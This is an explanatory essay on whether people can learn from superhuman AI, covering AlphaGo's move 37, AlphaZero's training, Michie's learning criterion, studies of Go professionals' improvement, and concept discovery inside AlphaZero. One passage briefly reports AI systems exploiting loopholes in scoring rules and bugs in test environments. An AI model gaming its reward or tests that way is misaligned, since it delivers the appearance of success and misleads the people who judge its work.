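# Can people learn the methods of AI systems that outperform them?

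## What would it mean to learn from a machine that outperforms us?

A superhuman system is an AI system that performs a given task better than the best people do. A program that can beat every living chess player is superhuman at chess even if it can do nothing else. Such systems now exist for board games, protein structure prediction and parts of mathematics, and their makers often cannot explain how they arrive at a particular answer. Researchers in several fields have therefore asked whether people can learn from these systems. They look for knowledge transfer, a lasting gain in what a person can do or explain without the machine.

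A well-known example of the problem comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, in Seoul. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone on the side nearer the centre. Go players learn from childhood to use the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, the DeepMind researcher David Silver, who was in Seoul, says players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver gives the move much of the credit.

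DeepMind's own staff did not understand the move either. Marc Lanctot, who had helped make the program, watched from the London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and AlphaGo was explaining the moves. At move 37 the colleague stopped, then tried to work out aloud why the program had chosen it. The room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. They could not look it up because the program produced only moves and estimates of who was winning.

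### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

DeepMind built a series of these programs. The original AlphaGo started from databases of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself (see the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaZero, which applies the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero, the easiest of them to describe, has two parts, a neural network and a search.

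The network takes in a board position s and outputs a list of probabilities p and a value v. The list has one probability for each move, which is higher if the move looks more promising. The value is the expected result of the game from that position, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. In symbols, (p, v) = f(s), where f depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, θ.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, tests these first impressions. From the current position, the program explores many possible continuations. At each step it favours moves that the network gave a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has seldom tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result counts for or against the moves that led there. So if a move looks strong at first but goes wrong a few turns later, the program tries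 it less and less often. At the end, the program converts the number of times it tried each available move into a new set of probabilities, π, and chooses its move from those.

Training ties the two parts together. AlphaZero begins with random values of θ, so its first games are nonsense. It plays both sides, and the rules supply the final result z. The program then adjusts θ to make this quantity smaller:

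l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large. The network learns mostly from the second term. Because the search looks ahead, its probabilities π are usually better than the network's own probabilities p, and the network gradually learns to suggest moves that it once needed a search to find. The next search starts from those better suggestions and finds even better moves. Silver describes the process as small discoveries built on one another millions of times.

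AlphaZero learned chess without human games and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training on several thousand specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

For a student, the more important difference between the two programs is how they evaluate a position. The Stockfish of that time added up features that people had named and weighted, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Someone who disagreed with an evaluation could see which feature was responsible. AlphaZero's v comes from a network whose numbers are unlabelled. Yet much of what the network learned was familiar. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered all twelve of the most popular human chess openings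 in self-play. AlphaGo Zero likewise rediscovered joseki, the corner sequences that Go players have refined over many generations, then dropped some in favour of its own.

### What the machine knows and people do not

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning about ideas people already have, and knowledge people lack altogether. They set computing power aside, since nobody can learn to examine 80 thousand positions a second, and call the other two superhuman knowledge.

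Real programs combine learned knowledge with search. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second, roughly a nine-hundredth as many as Stockfish, and never lost to it, so much of its strength must come from what its network learned. But no person can search nearly that fast, and an individual move may rest on a calculation that no one could repeat at the board. There may be no idea behind such a move for a student to learn. Even for move 37, it is hard to say how much came from an idea and how much from search.

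Schut and colleagues draw human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, where H is what people know and M is what the machine knows. The overlap, M ∩ H, includes the popular openings and the old joseki. H − M is what only people know. M − H is machine-unique knowledge, and their example is move 37. They argue that most attempts to interpret AI systems have stayed inside the overlap, because researchers search the machine for ideas they already hold. Players who studied AlphaZero's games did notice new habits, such as frequently advancing the pawns near the edge of the board. But in Schut and colleagues' view, even these players were interpreting M in terms of H, which limits what anyone can find.

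The diagram is rough, partly because H differs from person to person. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) observe that what counts as new depends on whether the reference point is a single scientist, a field or the whole history of science. A beginner who picks up a standard opening from AlphaZero has learned from a machine, but any club coach could have taught the same opening. Showing that a person has learned something from M − H in the strict sense requires learners who already know nearly everything in H, which is why Schut and colleagues worked with four chess grandmasters. H also changes over time. According to Silver, Go players now regard the fifth-line shoulder hit as a reasonable move and part of the knowledge of the game.

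### A result, a skill or an understanding

People could learn AlphaGo's move 37 in quite different ways. A player might copy the move in a similar position because AlphaGo played it, which would give the player a result to use. A player might develop a sense of when the fifth-line shoulder hit is good or bad in positions AlphaGo never faced, which would be a skill. Or a player might be able to explain why the move works, what change on the board would spoil it, and what else follows from the same idea, and only this would be understanding.

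People can copy a machine's play without learning its method. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly with overbets, which are bets many times larger than the money already on the table. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that strong players had long ignored such bets because bad players made them for no reason. Anyone can make huge bets, but Brown says the technique works only in the right spots and with the right balance of hands, which takes skill.

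In a thought experiment about understanding, Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in physics, chemistry and biology. It would transform technology, but scientists would still not be satisfied, because they want to grasp how the predictions come about. To define this kind of understanding, they borrow a standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By that standard, scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without doing the exact calculation.

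If a machine found the best material ever for storing energy, chemists would have a great discovery but no new understanding unless they could use the underlying principle elsewhere. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues put AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, in the same class, as an oracle from which understanding might come later. One of their examples of understanding gained with a computer's help concerns ammonia under high pressure. Researchers expected a dense phase of ordinary ammonia molecules, but their computations produced alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry. It has since become a general principle for matter under pressure that chemists can apply without running a simulation.

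A patient benefits from an AI system's correct diagnosis whether or not the doctor could have made it. Schut and colleagues argue that doctors who learned the system's rationale could also apply it to cases and research questions the system was never built for. They want a world in which human capability does not come second.

Learning from a machine also requires judging what it does. Experts mistook move 37 for an error. Dharna and colleagues compare it with many cases in which AI systems found loopholes in their scoring rules or bugs in their test environments, and point out that the same optimisation process produces both the brilliant solutions and the exploits. An observer who cannot follow the method has trouble telling them apart. In Go, the final score settles the question within hours, but in medicine or engineering the answer may come late, or only after harm has occurred.

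A person and a machine together may not always beat the machine alone, though, so the case for learning should not depend on their doing so. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of machines that automate research, describes chess events in which people and programs played as teams. Human judgement helped while the programs were imperfect, but King warns that as the machine improves, the same contribution can become neutral or even harmful.

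### Michie's criterion and a fair test

A learner's feeling of having understood is weak evidence that knowledge has passed from machine to person, and so is a good explanation. King notes that language models can give persuasive accounts of their conclusions that do not describe how they reached them. Krenn and colleagues propose a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student and a referee then questions both. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of the student's explanations from that of the teacher's, the teacher is said to have understanding. But the test grades explanations, and Krenn and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether they are true. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) comes closer to a measurable criterion, which is that a reason counts as an explanation only if it enables the hearer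 to act in a more informed way. Telling a rejected loan applicant that the algorithm put out a "no" does not meet that condition.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, had already turned the idea into a yardstick in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out his three grades:

- Weak machine learning: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
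- Strong machine learning: the system also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as written rules.
- Ultra-strong machine learning: the system also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than a person who studied the training data alone.

AlphaZero meets only the weak grade. Taken literally, Michie's scheme would also exclude any lesson made up of example positions without a written rule, however much the pupils improved, because the ultra-strong grade includes the strong grade's requirements. The comparison at the end is the valuable part for the question of transfer.

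The comparison can be read in two ways. Muggleton and colleagues' summary requires the person's own performance to rise. Besold and Uckelman write of "joint performance", which could mean the performance of person and machine together. The two can differ widely. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI assistance did better on average than people without it. Such a gain could disappear once the assistance is removed, so only the first reading measures learning.

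Muggleton and colleagues put it in a form that an experiment can check. Let E be a set of examples and M(E) the rule that a machine learns from them (M here is the learning program, no longer a circle in a diagram). C(S, E) is the average accuracy with which people from a population S classify new cases after a brief study of the examples. C(S, M(E)) is their average accuracy after a brief study of the machine's rule. Michie's criterion then requires that

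C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

Most requirements of a fair test follow from this inequality. The test cases must be new to the learner, since a good score on familiar ones may show only that the learner remembers the answers. The learner must also work without the machine or its output. Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a rule by what people can do with it "without further sight". Learners should also be tested before the teaching, because a person who could already solve the problems has nothing to gain from the lesson.

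The experiment also needs a group that studies the data without being taught, because people improve at most tasks merely by doing them. Scores can rise after a lesson even if the lesson did nothing or did harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. Some of the rules fell within what they call a cognitive window, a limit on how demanding an explanation can be and still help. People who studied those rules did better than people who learned by themselves, but people who studied rules outside the window did significantly worse than the self-taught. Their scores might still have risen between the first test and the last, and without the self-taught group an experimenter could have reported that as a success.

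When people fail to learn from a machine, comparing them with a group taught by human experts can help to show why. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title as Muggleton and colleagues', one group learned by itself, one from explanations that a language model had helped to generate, and one from short explanations by human experts. If people learn from the experts' explanations but not from the machine's, the subject can be taught and the problem is the machine's explanations.

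Michie's comparison is harder to set up for a system like AlphaZero. He had in mind programs that learn from a set of examples, which a person could also study. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and generated its own examples, comprising millions of moves, so the experimenter must decide what "the data alone" should mean. Giving the comparison group only the rules would make the comparison too weak. It would be fairer to give them the same positions, machine moves and study time as the group being taught, and leave out only what the lesson adds.

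Finding enough learners is also a problem. Muggleton and colleagues could recruit many students because their task was the grandparent relation disguised as chemistry, and any of the researchers could have written down the machine's rule for it. When the material lies in M − H, the suitable learners are a handful of the world's best experts, and splitting them into groups leaves very little to compare.

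## Do experts improve by watching stronger machines play?

Professional Go is a good test case for this question. Archives hold every move of its major games going back decades, and superhuman programs arrived within a short, well-documented period. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so each recorded game shows how the players perform unaided.

Professional Go players use stronger programs to analyze moves, rather than only watching them play. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the programs that professionals began to train with in 2017. For any position, such a program shows three to five good moves, the chance of winning after each, and the five to ten moves likely to follow. If the player tries a different move, it shows the best reply. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the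 world in 2020, said in an interview that a move is an error if it lowers the winning probability from 60 to 40 percent. Players used to replay their games together and argue about which moves had been mistakes, but he said the programs had made that almost meaningless. Players still have to work out for themselves why a move is good or bad.

### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored the moves with KataGo, an open-source superhuman program. In each position KataGo chose its own best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The decision quality index is

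DQI = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

A move that lowers the player's chance of winning by three percentage points scores 97, while one that differs from KataGo's but is just as good scores 100. The analysis used 10,000 simulated game patterns for each decision, 58 billion in all.

Shin and colleagues then compared move quality across years, controlling for who was playing so that an influx of stronger players could not create a trend. Quality hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after superhuman AI arrived. The average move that followed a known sequence, or came after the game had already left one, improved by about 0.6 points. That is small for one move, but the gains add up over the thirty moves each player makes in the first sixty.

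They also measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in the database and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. The index drifts downwards over the decades, because the more games the database holds, the longer a new game takes to differ from all of them. It jumped after 2016 and 2017, which means that players were breaking with precedent earlier in the game.

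Novel moves also became much better. Before superhuman AI, a novel move scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage of the game, and afterwards about 0.09 points lower. Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and familiar ones by about 0.6. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to decision quality than familiar ones, which is true of their improvement but not of their average quality. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the better play.

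Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period, 2015 to 2019, in more detail. They analyzed the first thirty moves of 24,973 games, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. For each player in each game, they averaged the difference in winning probability between the player's fifteen moves and the best moves according to Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Before February 2017, the average difference was 2.47 percentage points. That month, an update to Leela, a predecessor of Leela Zero, gave the public access to superhuman play. Over the following years, the average difference shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. The number of serious errors, moves that lowered a player's winning probability by ten points or more, fell by about a third.

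Professional Go players as a group began to improve when they could analyze their own positions with a machine. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but DeepMind published only a scientific article about it and did not release the program. Choi and colleagues found that professionals' move quality stayed flat for eleven months, until the Go program Leela came out, and then began to rise at once. During those months, professionals could study AlphaGo's published games, including move 37, but there were few of them. A handful of people may still have learned a lot. Fan Hui, then the European champion, lost five private games to AlphaGo, and Scientific American recounts that he came to see the game completely differently and climbed the world rankings.

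### Did the machines cause the improvement?

Go changed in other ways during these decades. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how the internet sped up the spread of ideas and how the player network went from many small groups to a few large ones. Gradual changes like these do not easily explain a sharp bend after 66 flat years. But they could have helped spread the machines' new ideas, and a professional may well have learned a machine's move from a colleague without ever using the program.

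Choi and colleagues had no records of which players used the programs, so they compared players by age and nationality instead. Players under 27 and older players had followed parallel trends before Leela's release, and afterwards the younger group gained between 0.20 and 0.27 points more. Players from China and South Korea improved more than players from Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted far less public interest and where, according to an expert they interviewed, people regard Go as an art form. Young people may learn anything new faster, and training differs between countries in more ways than access to AI. But these objections are unrelated to each other, and both comparisons suggest that the programs helped. Older players and Japanese players also used the programs, so the comparisons probably understate the effect.

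Practice is a more serious rival explanation. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied over 20,000 chess players and more than 500,000 tournament games from the period when chess computers first spread. Commercial machines reached Western Europe from 1977, and players' results there improved afterwards. The machines reached the Soviet Union only after 1989, and Soviet players then partly caught up. Early models gave better practice to a player with the white pieces, and the study found that people did improve more with white. The gains were larger where human opponents were scarce, and only players weaker than the machines of the day benefited.

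The first game-playing machines played at amateur level at best, so their play contained no ideas that strong players lacked. They were still useful as practice opponents because they were always available. Improvement after using a machine is therefore not enough to show that people learned something from it that no person already knew.

Choi and colleagues tried to rule out practice against programs as the explanation for Go by looking at Crazy Stone, an older program, and found no improvement after its release. But Crazy Stone's rating was below 2,000 on a scale where the best humans reach about 3,800, and a professional gets little practice from an opponent that weak. The check therefore does not rule out that superhuman programs were also useful as sparring partners. Choi and colleagues also found that after 2017 professionals more often chose the move that a very strong program rated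 best. They treat this as confirmation that people learned from AI, but players who improve for any reason will agree with such a program more often.

The improvement among top professionals is harder to explain by practice alone, because they already had strong opponents and knew most of what other people could teach them about the opening. The best tenth of players reduced their average loss by up to 45 percent, compared with up to 49 percent for the weakest players.

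Gaessler and Piezunka found that people with access to chess computers also became less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Unlike human players, computers do not blunder from tiredness, so these people had practised against opponents that made almost no such mistakes and had learned less about punishing them.

### When the judge is also the teacher

Choi and colleagues scored professionals' moves with Leela Zero, which many of the professionals had trained with. If Leela Zero rated some opening too highly, a player who copied the mistake would appear to have improved. Shin and colleagues used KataGo and found the same upward bend in move quality, so a quirk of one program probably doesn't explain the result. But both programs learned by self-play with similar methods, so they could both misrate the same moves.

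Game results are a more independent measure. They can show whether people who probably learned more from the machines now win more often against people who learned less, though not whether a whole profession has improved, because every game between two people still has one winner and one loser. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, since the younger group was maturing while the older group aged. With controls for individual players and their rankings, the younger players' extra advantage was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of it. So the moves that the programs rate highly seem to help win games between people, but the measured effect is small.

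The chess study avoids the circularity, since it measured performance in tournaments against human opponents. Its machines, however, were mostly not superhuman.

### How much of it is memory?

Experts have long adopted openings on someone else's authority. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had become popular and had a respectable record. Beheim notes that it vanished from professional games soon afterwards.

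TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, changed how experts play certain opening rolls. It learned mainly by playing against itself. For these rolls, experts used to leave a single piece exposed on a valuable point, where the opponent might hit it. TD-Gammon rated it better to separate the two rearmost pieces, and tournament players came to agree. But a game of backgammon can open with only fifteen different rolls, so a player can memorise the best move for each without knowing why it is best.

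Go players also memorise openings. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver says that professionals study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero invented and that these have become the norm in top competitions. Beheim analysed 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived change in opening moves after the machines arrived. The two accounts are compatible because Beheim's analysis concentrates on the first two moves, and new corner sequences can spread without changing those.

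Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorisation could explain their results. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016. This rules out the simplest kind of copying, but a player might have memorised KataGo's second choice, or the favourite of a different program.

The quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 percent of games had left every sequence in the database by move 21. This is the study's best evidence that players did more than memorize moves, since nobody can recall the right move for a position that has never occurred before. However, a Go position counts as new if even one distant stone is different, so the corner where the player has to move may look exactly like one they recently studied.

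Another test included only the moves that players made just after their opponent had left the machine's preferred line. These moves also improved, although players could have memorised some of them because the training programs show replies to such deviations. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from machine self-play to the database as if they dated from before 2016, so that human moves copied from those sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty barely changed.

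Together, the tests make it very unlikely that professionals were simply reciting long sequences. The players could still have memorised many local patterns and recognised where each one fits. That would be a useful skill, because recognising the right pattern on an unfamiliar board requires judgement, but it is less demanding than grasping the idea behind the moves.

### Does the improvement last beyond the opening?

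Sixty moves are less than a third of a typical game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports an average of 216 moves across 30,995 games between Korean professionals. Choi and colleagues also measured later moves and found that the effect faded. Younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older players over moves 1 to 30, but only 0.050 more over moves 1 to 180.

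The second average includes the opening. Without the first thirty moves, the extra gain over the other 150 is roughly 0.02 points per move, about a tenth of the opening figure. This calculation is rough because some games end before move 180. It also compares age groups, so it leaves out any improvement that both groups shared. But the plain averages for all players also show the largest gains in the opening.

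Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to uncertainty. An almost empty board offers the most options, so players had relied on convention there and had the most to learn, whereas later positions are easier to evaluate. Memorization would produce the same pattern, since only early positions recur. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) does find a change later in the game, though in style and not in quality. The researchers measured how much different parts of the board depend on one another, treating each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. They repeatedly placed an extra stone at random and recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each part changed. Two parts have a strong link if they are close together and their forecasts tend to shift together,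 with further weight for factors such as how exposed a group is to capture. The study measures tension by λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when one move can affect many unsettled fights at once.

Total tension over the first 200 moves of professional games was higher after 2016 than before. General improvement would not explain this increase, because higher-ranked players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked players. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unresolved. They add that professionals did not adopt the simple spatial habits of a mixed group of tournament programs, such as playing further from the previous move and closer to the edge.

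The dates weaken this conclusion. Tension was stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, although it peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with programs such as Crazy Stone, but Crazy Stone was far weaker than professional players, so something else must have started the trend, even if superhuman programs later strengthened it. More complicated positions also don't show that players handle them well. In balanced games, human error rates still climbed steadily through the late middlegame, while the programs' rates seemed to stay low.

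### What a game record leaves out

The records indicate that experts can improve by studying a stronger machine's moves and evaluations, and that some of what they learn carries over to whole-board positions they have never seen. The evidence is strong for about the first fifty moves of a Go game and limited after that. In terms of the earlier distinction between results, skill and understanding, the professionals have learned many results and very probably some skill.

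Game records don't show whether experts understand the moves they play, because a copied move looks the same as one the player could explain. A strong player may also have a skill they can't describe. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a study based on 271 hours of professional chess commentary, quotes a commentator at the 2024 world championship who called some weak squares "quite ugly" and admitted he could not explain why. In the same commentary, "the engine says" and "the computer says" occur a total of 158 times. A commentator can repeat the machine's verdict without being able to give a reason for it.

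To tell imitation from understanding, a researcher would need pairs of positions that differ only in the placement of one stone, where the machine's move works in one position and fails in the other. A player who has only learned the pattern will tend to play the move in both, while a player who understands the move will avoid it where it fails and be able to say what changed. Such pairs rarely occur in tournament games, so someone has to construct them.

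## Can new concepts be found inside a model and taught to people?

Game records contain moves but not the ideas behind them, so researchers who want to teach the ideas of a program like AlphaZero can look inside its neural network. When the network evaluates a chess position, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. If the network has learned something about king safety, these numbers should differ consistently between positions where the king is safe and those where it is exposed.

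The list of activations, z, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called a concept vector, v. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of the vector and add up the results, which gives the dot product v·z. A network could store a concept in a more complicated way, but the assumption has worked surprisingly often.

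### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, began with concepts that chess players already have. They represented each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for the bishop pair, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions count the difference in pawns or score how freely the pieces can move. The team took some of these functions from the chess engine Stockfish, whose programmers had written them by hand, and added 116 of their own.

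For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the activations:

g(z) = w·z + b

Training picks the weights w that minimise the average of (g(z) − c)², where c is the true value of the concept, plus a penalty λ‖w‖₁. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few activations. Training the probe does not change AlphaZero's own network. The positions came from 100,000 human games, and the team tested each probe on 30,000 positions that were not used to train it.

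A probe could predict a concept well even if AlphaZero had not learned it. For example, the board shows who has the bishop pair, so a probe might do well on the raw board too. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network with random weights, and looked for an improvement over both.

Researchers used probes to detect a wide range of concepts in AlphaZero's network. In many cases the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. Within the trained network, their accuracy rose from layer to layer and typically levelled off around the tenth of twenty layers. AlphaZero had trained only by playing against itself, so it learned these concepts without human teaching.

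Some of the mismatches are also informative. One probe used AlphaZero's activations to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. Its worst errors included twelve positions that it rated too favourably for White, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Apparently Stockfish's formula still counted the queen, while AlphaZero's activations already reflected its loss. Late in training, Stockfish's score for material also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drift away from human concepts in the deeper layers of another chess network.

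A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, but AlphaZero may not use that information to choose its moves. McGrath and colleagues accept that their results are correlations. Probing has a more serious limit as a way to learn from the machine, because a probe can find only what somebody has already written down as a function, so it cannot find anything in M − H, the machine's knowledge that people lack. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either choose the move or compute features outside their list, and any new ideas would be among those features.

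### A direction that separates chosen plans from rejected ones

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody had named. The paper is the journal version of the 2023 work that introduced the M and H circles. Nobody can label examples of an unnamed concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's search instead of labels. If AlphaZero prefers one plan to another for a reason, its activations should differ between the two.

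The LessWrong forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects this approach with researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods, which need no human labels, should also work on superhuman systems.

Schut and colleagues first looked for positions likely to involve advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, which means the stronger one would score about 60 percent against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions chose different moves. AlphaZero probably learned the ideas behind these disagreements late in training, so they are unlikely to be elementary.

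For each position they ran the search and recorded the line of play that AlphaZero chose, as a sequence of future positions. They also recorded a rejected line, one that the search had rated lower or visited less often. If the two lines were about equally good, they discarded the pair, because the choice might have been arbitrary. They then looked for a vector v whose dot product with the activations is higher along the chosen line at every step:

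minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t up to T.

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, z⁻(t) is the same for the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁ sets most entries of v to zero, which fits the idea that a concept is a single unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant attached. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later. Each extra line adds conditions on v, which makes v less likely to pick up noise or a mixture of several concepts.

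As printed, the formula has a trivial solution. If every entry of v is zero, both sides of each inequality are zero, all the conditions hold, and ‖v‖₁ is as small as it can be. The actual computation must have excluded this answer somehow. The appendix to the 2023 version names the software that solved the problem but gives no rule for excluding zero, and the main text of the 2025 version gives none either. The usual remedy is to require a margin, so that the chosen line has to score higher by at least 1:

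v·(z⁺(t) − z⁻(t)) ≥ 1.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. At the first step, the activations along the chosen line exceed those along the rejected line by (0.1, 0.7), and at the next by (0.2, 0.5). A vector (a, b) then has to satisfy 0.1a + 0.7b ≥ 1 and 0.2a + 0.5b ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest sum is (0, 2), which gives 1.4 at the first step and 1 at the second. The first activation gets no weight, even though it was also slightly higher along the chosen line. Minimising the ordinary length of the vector would give roughly (0.69, 1.72), which uses both activations.

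A margin of 2 would double the vector to (0, 4) without changing its direction. The missing detail therefore makes the work harder to repeat, but it does not cast doubt on the method.

The size of the network is a bigger problem. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. With so many numbers to adjust, a search can easily find a vector that separates two lines of play from one position, but the vector may describe nothing beyond that position. Other vectors will describe concepts that every club player knows. Schut and colleagues expected both kinds and built two filters to remove them.

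### Teaching the candidates to a weaker AlphaZero

They define a concept as knowledge that another learner can pick up and use. They tested each candidate by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero.

The teaching material consisted of prototypes, which are positions chosen because they show the concept. To find them, Schut and colleagues ran the search on many other positions and kept those where the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero plays Qc1, a quiet queen move that begins to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, although it looks slow and gives Black time to respond.

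The student had to know how to play chess without knowing the concept. Schut and colleagues had saved copies of AlphaZero from different stages of its training. To choose a student, they measured how often each copy agreed with the finished program on the best move for the concept's prototypes:

overlap = (positions where both rank the same move first) / (all positions tested)

They picked the latest copy with an overlap below 0.2. They then divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. On the training set, they adjusted the student to make this quantity smaller:

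loss = Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x))

where π_t(x) and π_s(x) are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to the possible moves in position x, and KL measures how far apart they are. Finally, they measured the overlap again on the test set, which the student had never seen.

A weak player will improve after studying almost any of a strong player's games, so Schut and colleagues trained other students for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's choices as the answers. These students improved much less than the ones that studied prototypes. The prototype students needed 50 passes through a small set to reach a level on the unseen prototypes that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. The teachability stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

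The students trained on prototypes did better than the students trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. Prototypes seem to be better training material in general, so some of the gain may have little to do with the particular concept. The students were also less-trained AlphaZero networks, and a lesson that suits them may not suit a person.

### New to whom?

To judge whether a concept was new, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They fed positions from both through AlphaZero's network and arranged the activations at each layer in a table with one row per position. They used the table's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts in the games.

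At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, which belongs to the part that chooses moves, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The rank of the raw input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, 728 against 730, so more varied boards do not explain the difference. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

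They then gave each concept a novelty score. From each set of games they computed a list of basic directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, and tried to rebuild the concept vector by mixing the first k of them. The score is the difference between the two errors:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

where β and γ are the mixing weights that make each error as small as possible. If the directions from human games leave an error of 0.5 and those from AlphaZero's games an error of 0.3, the score is 0.2. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those also passed the novelty test.

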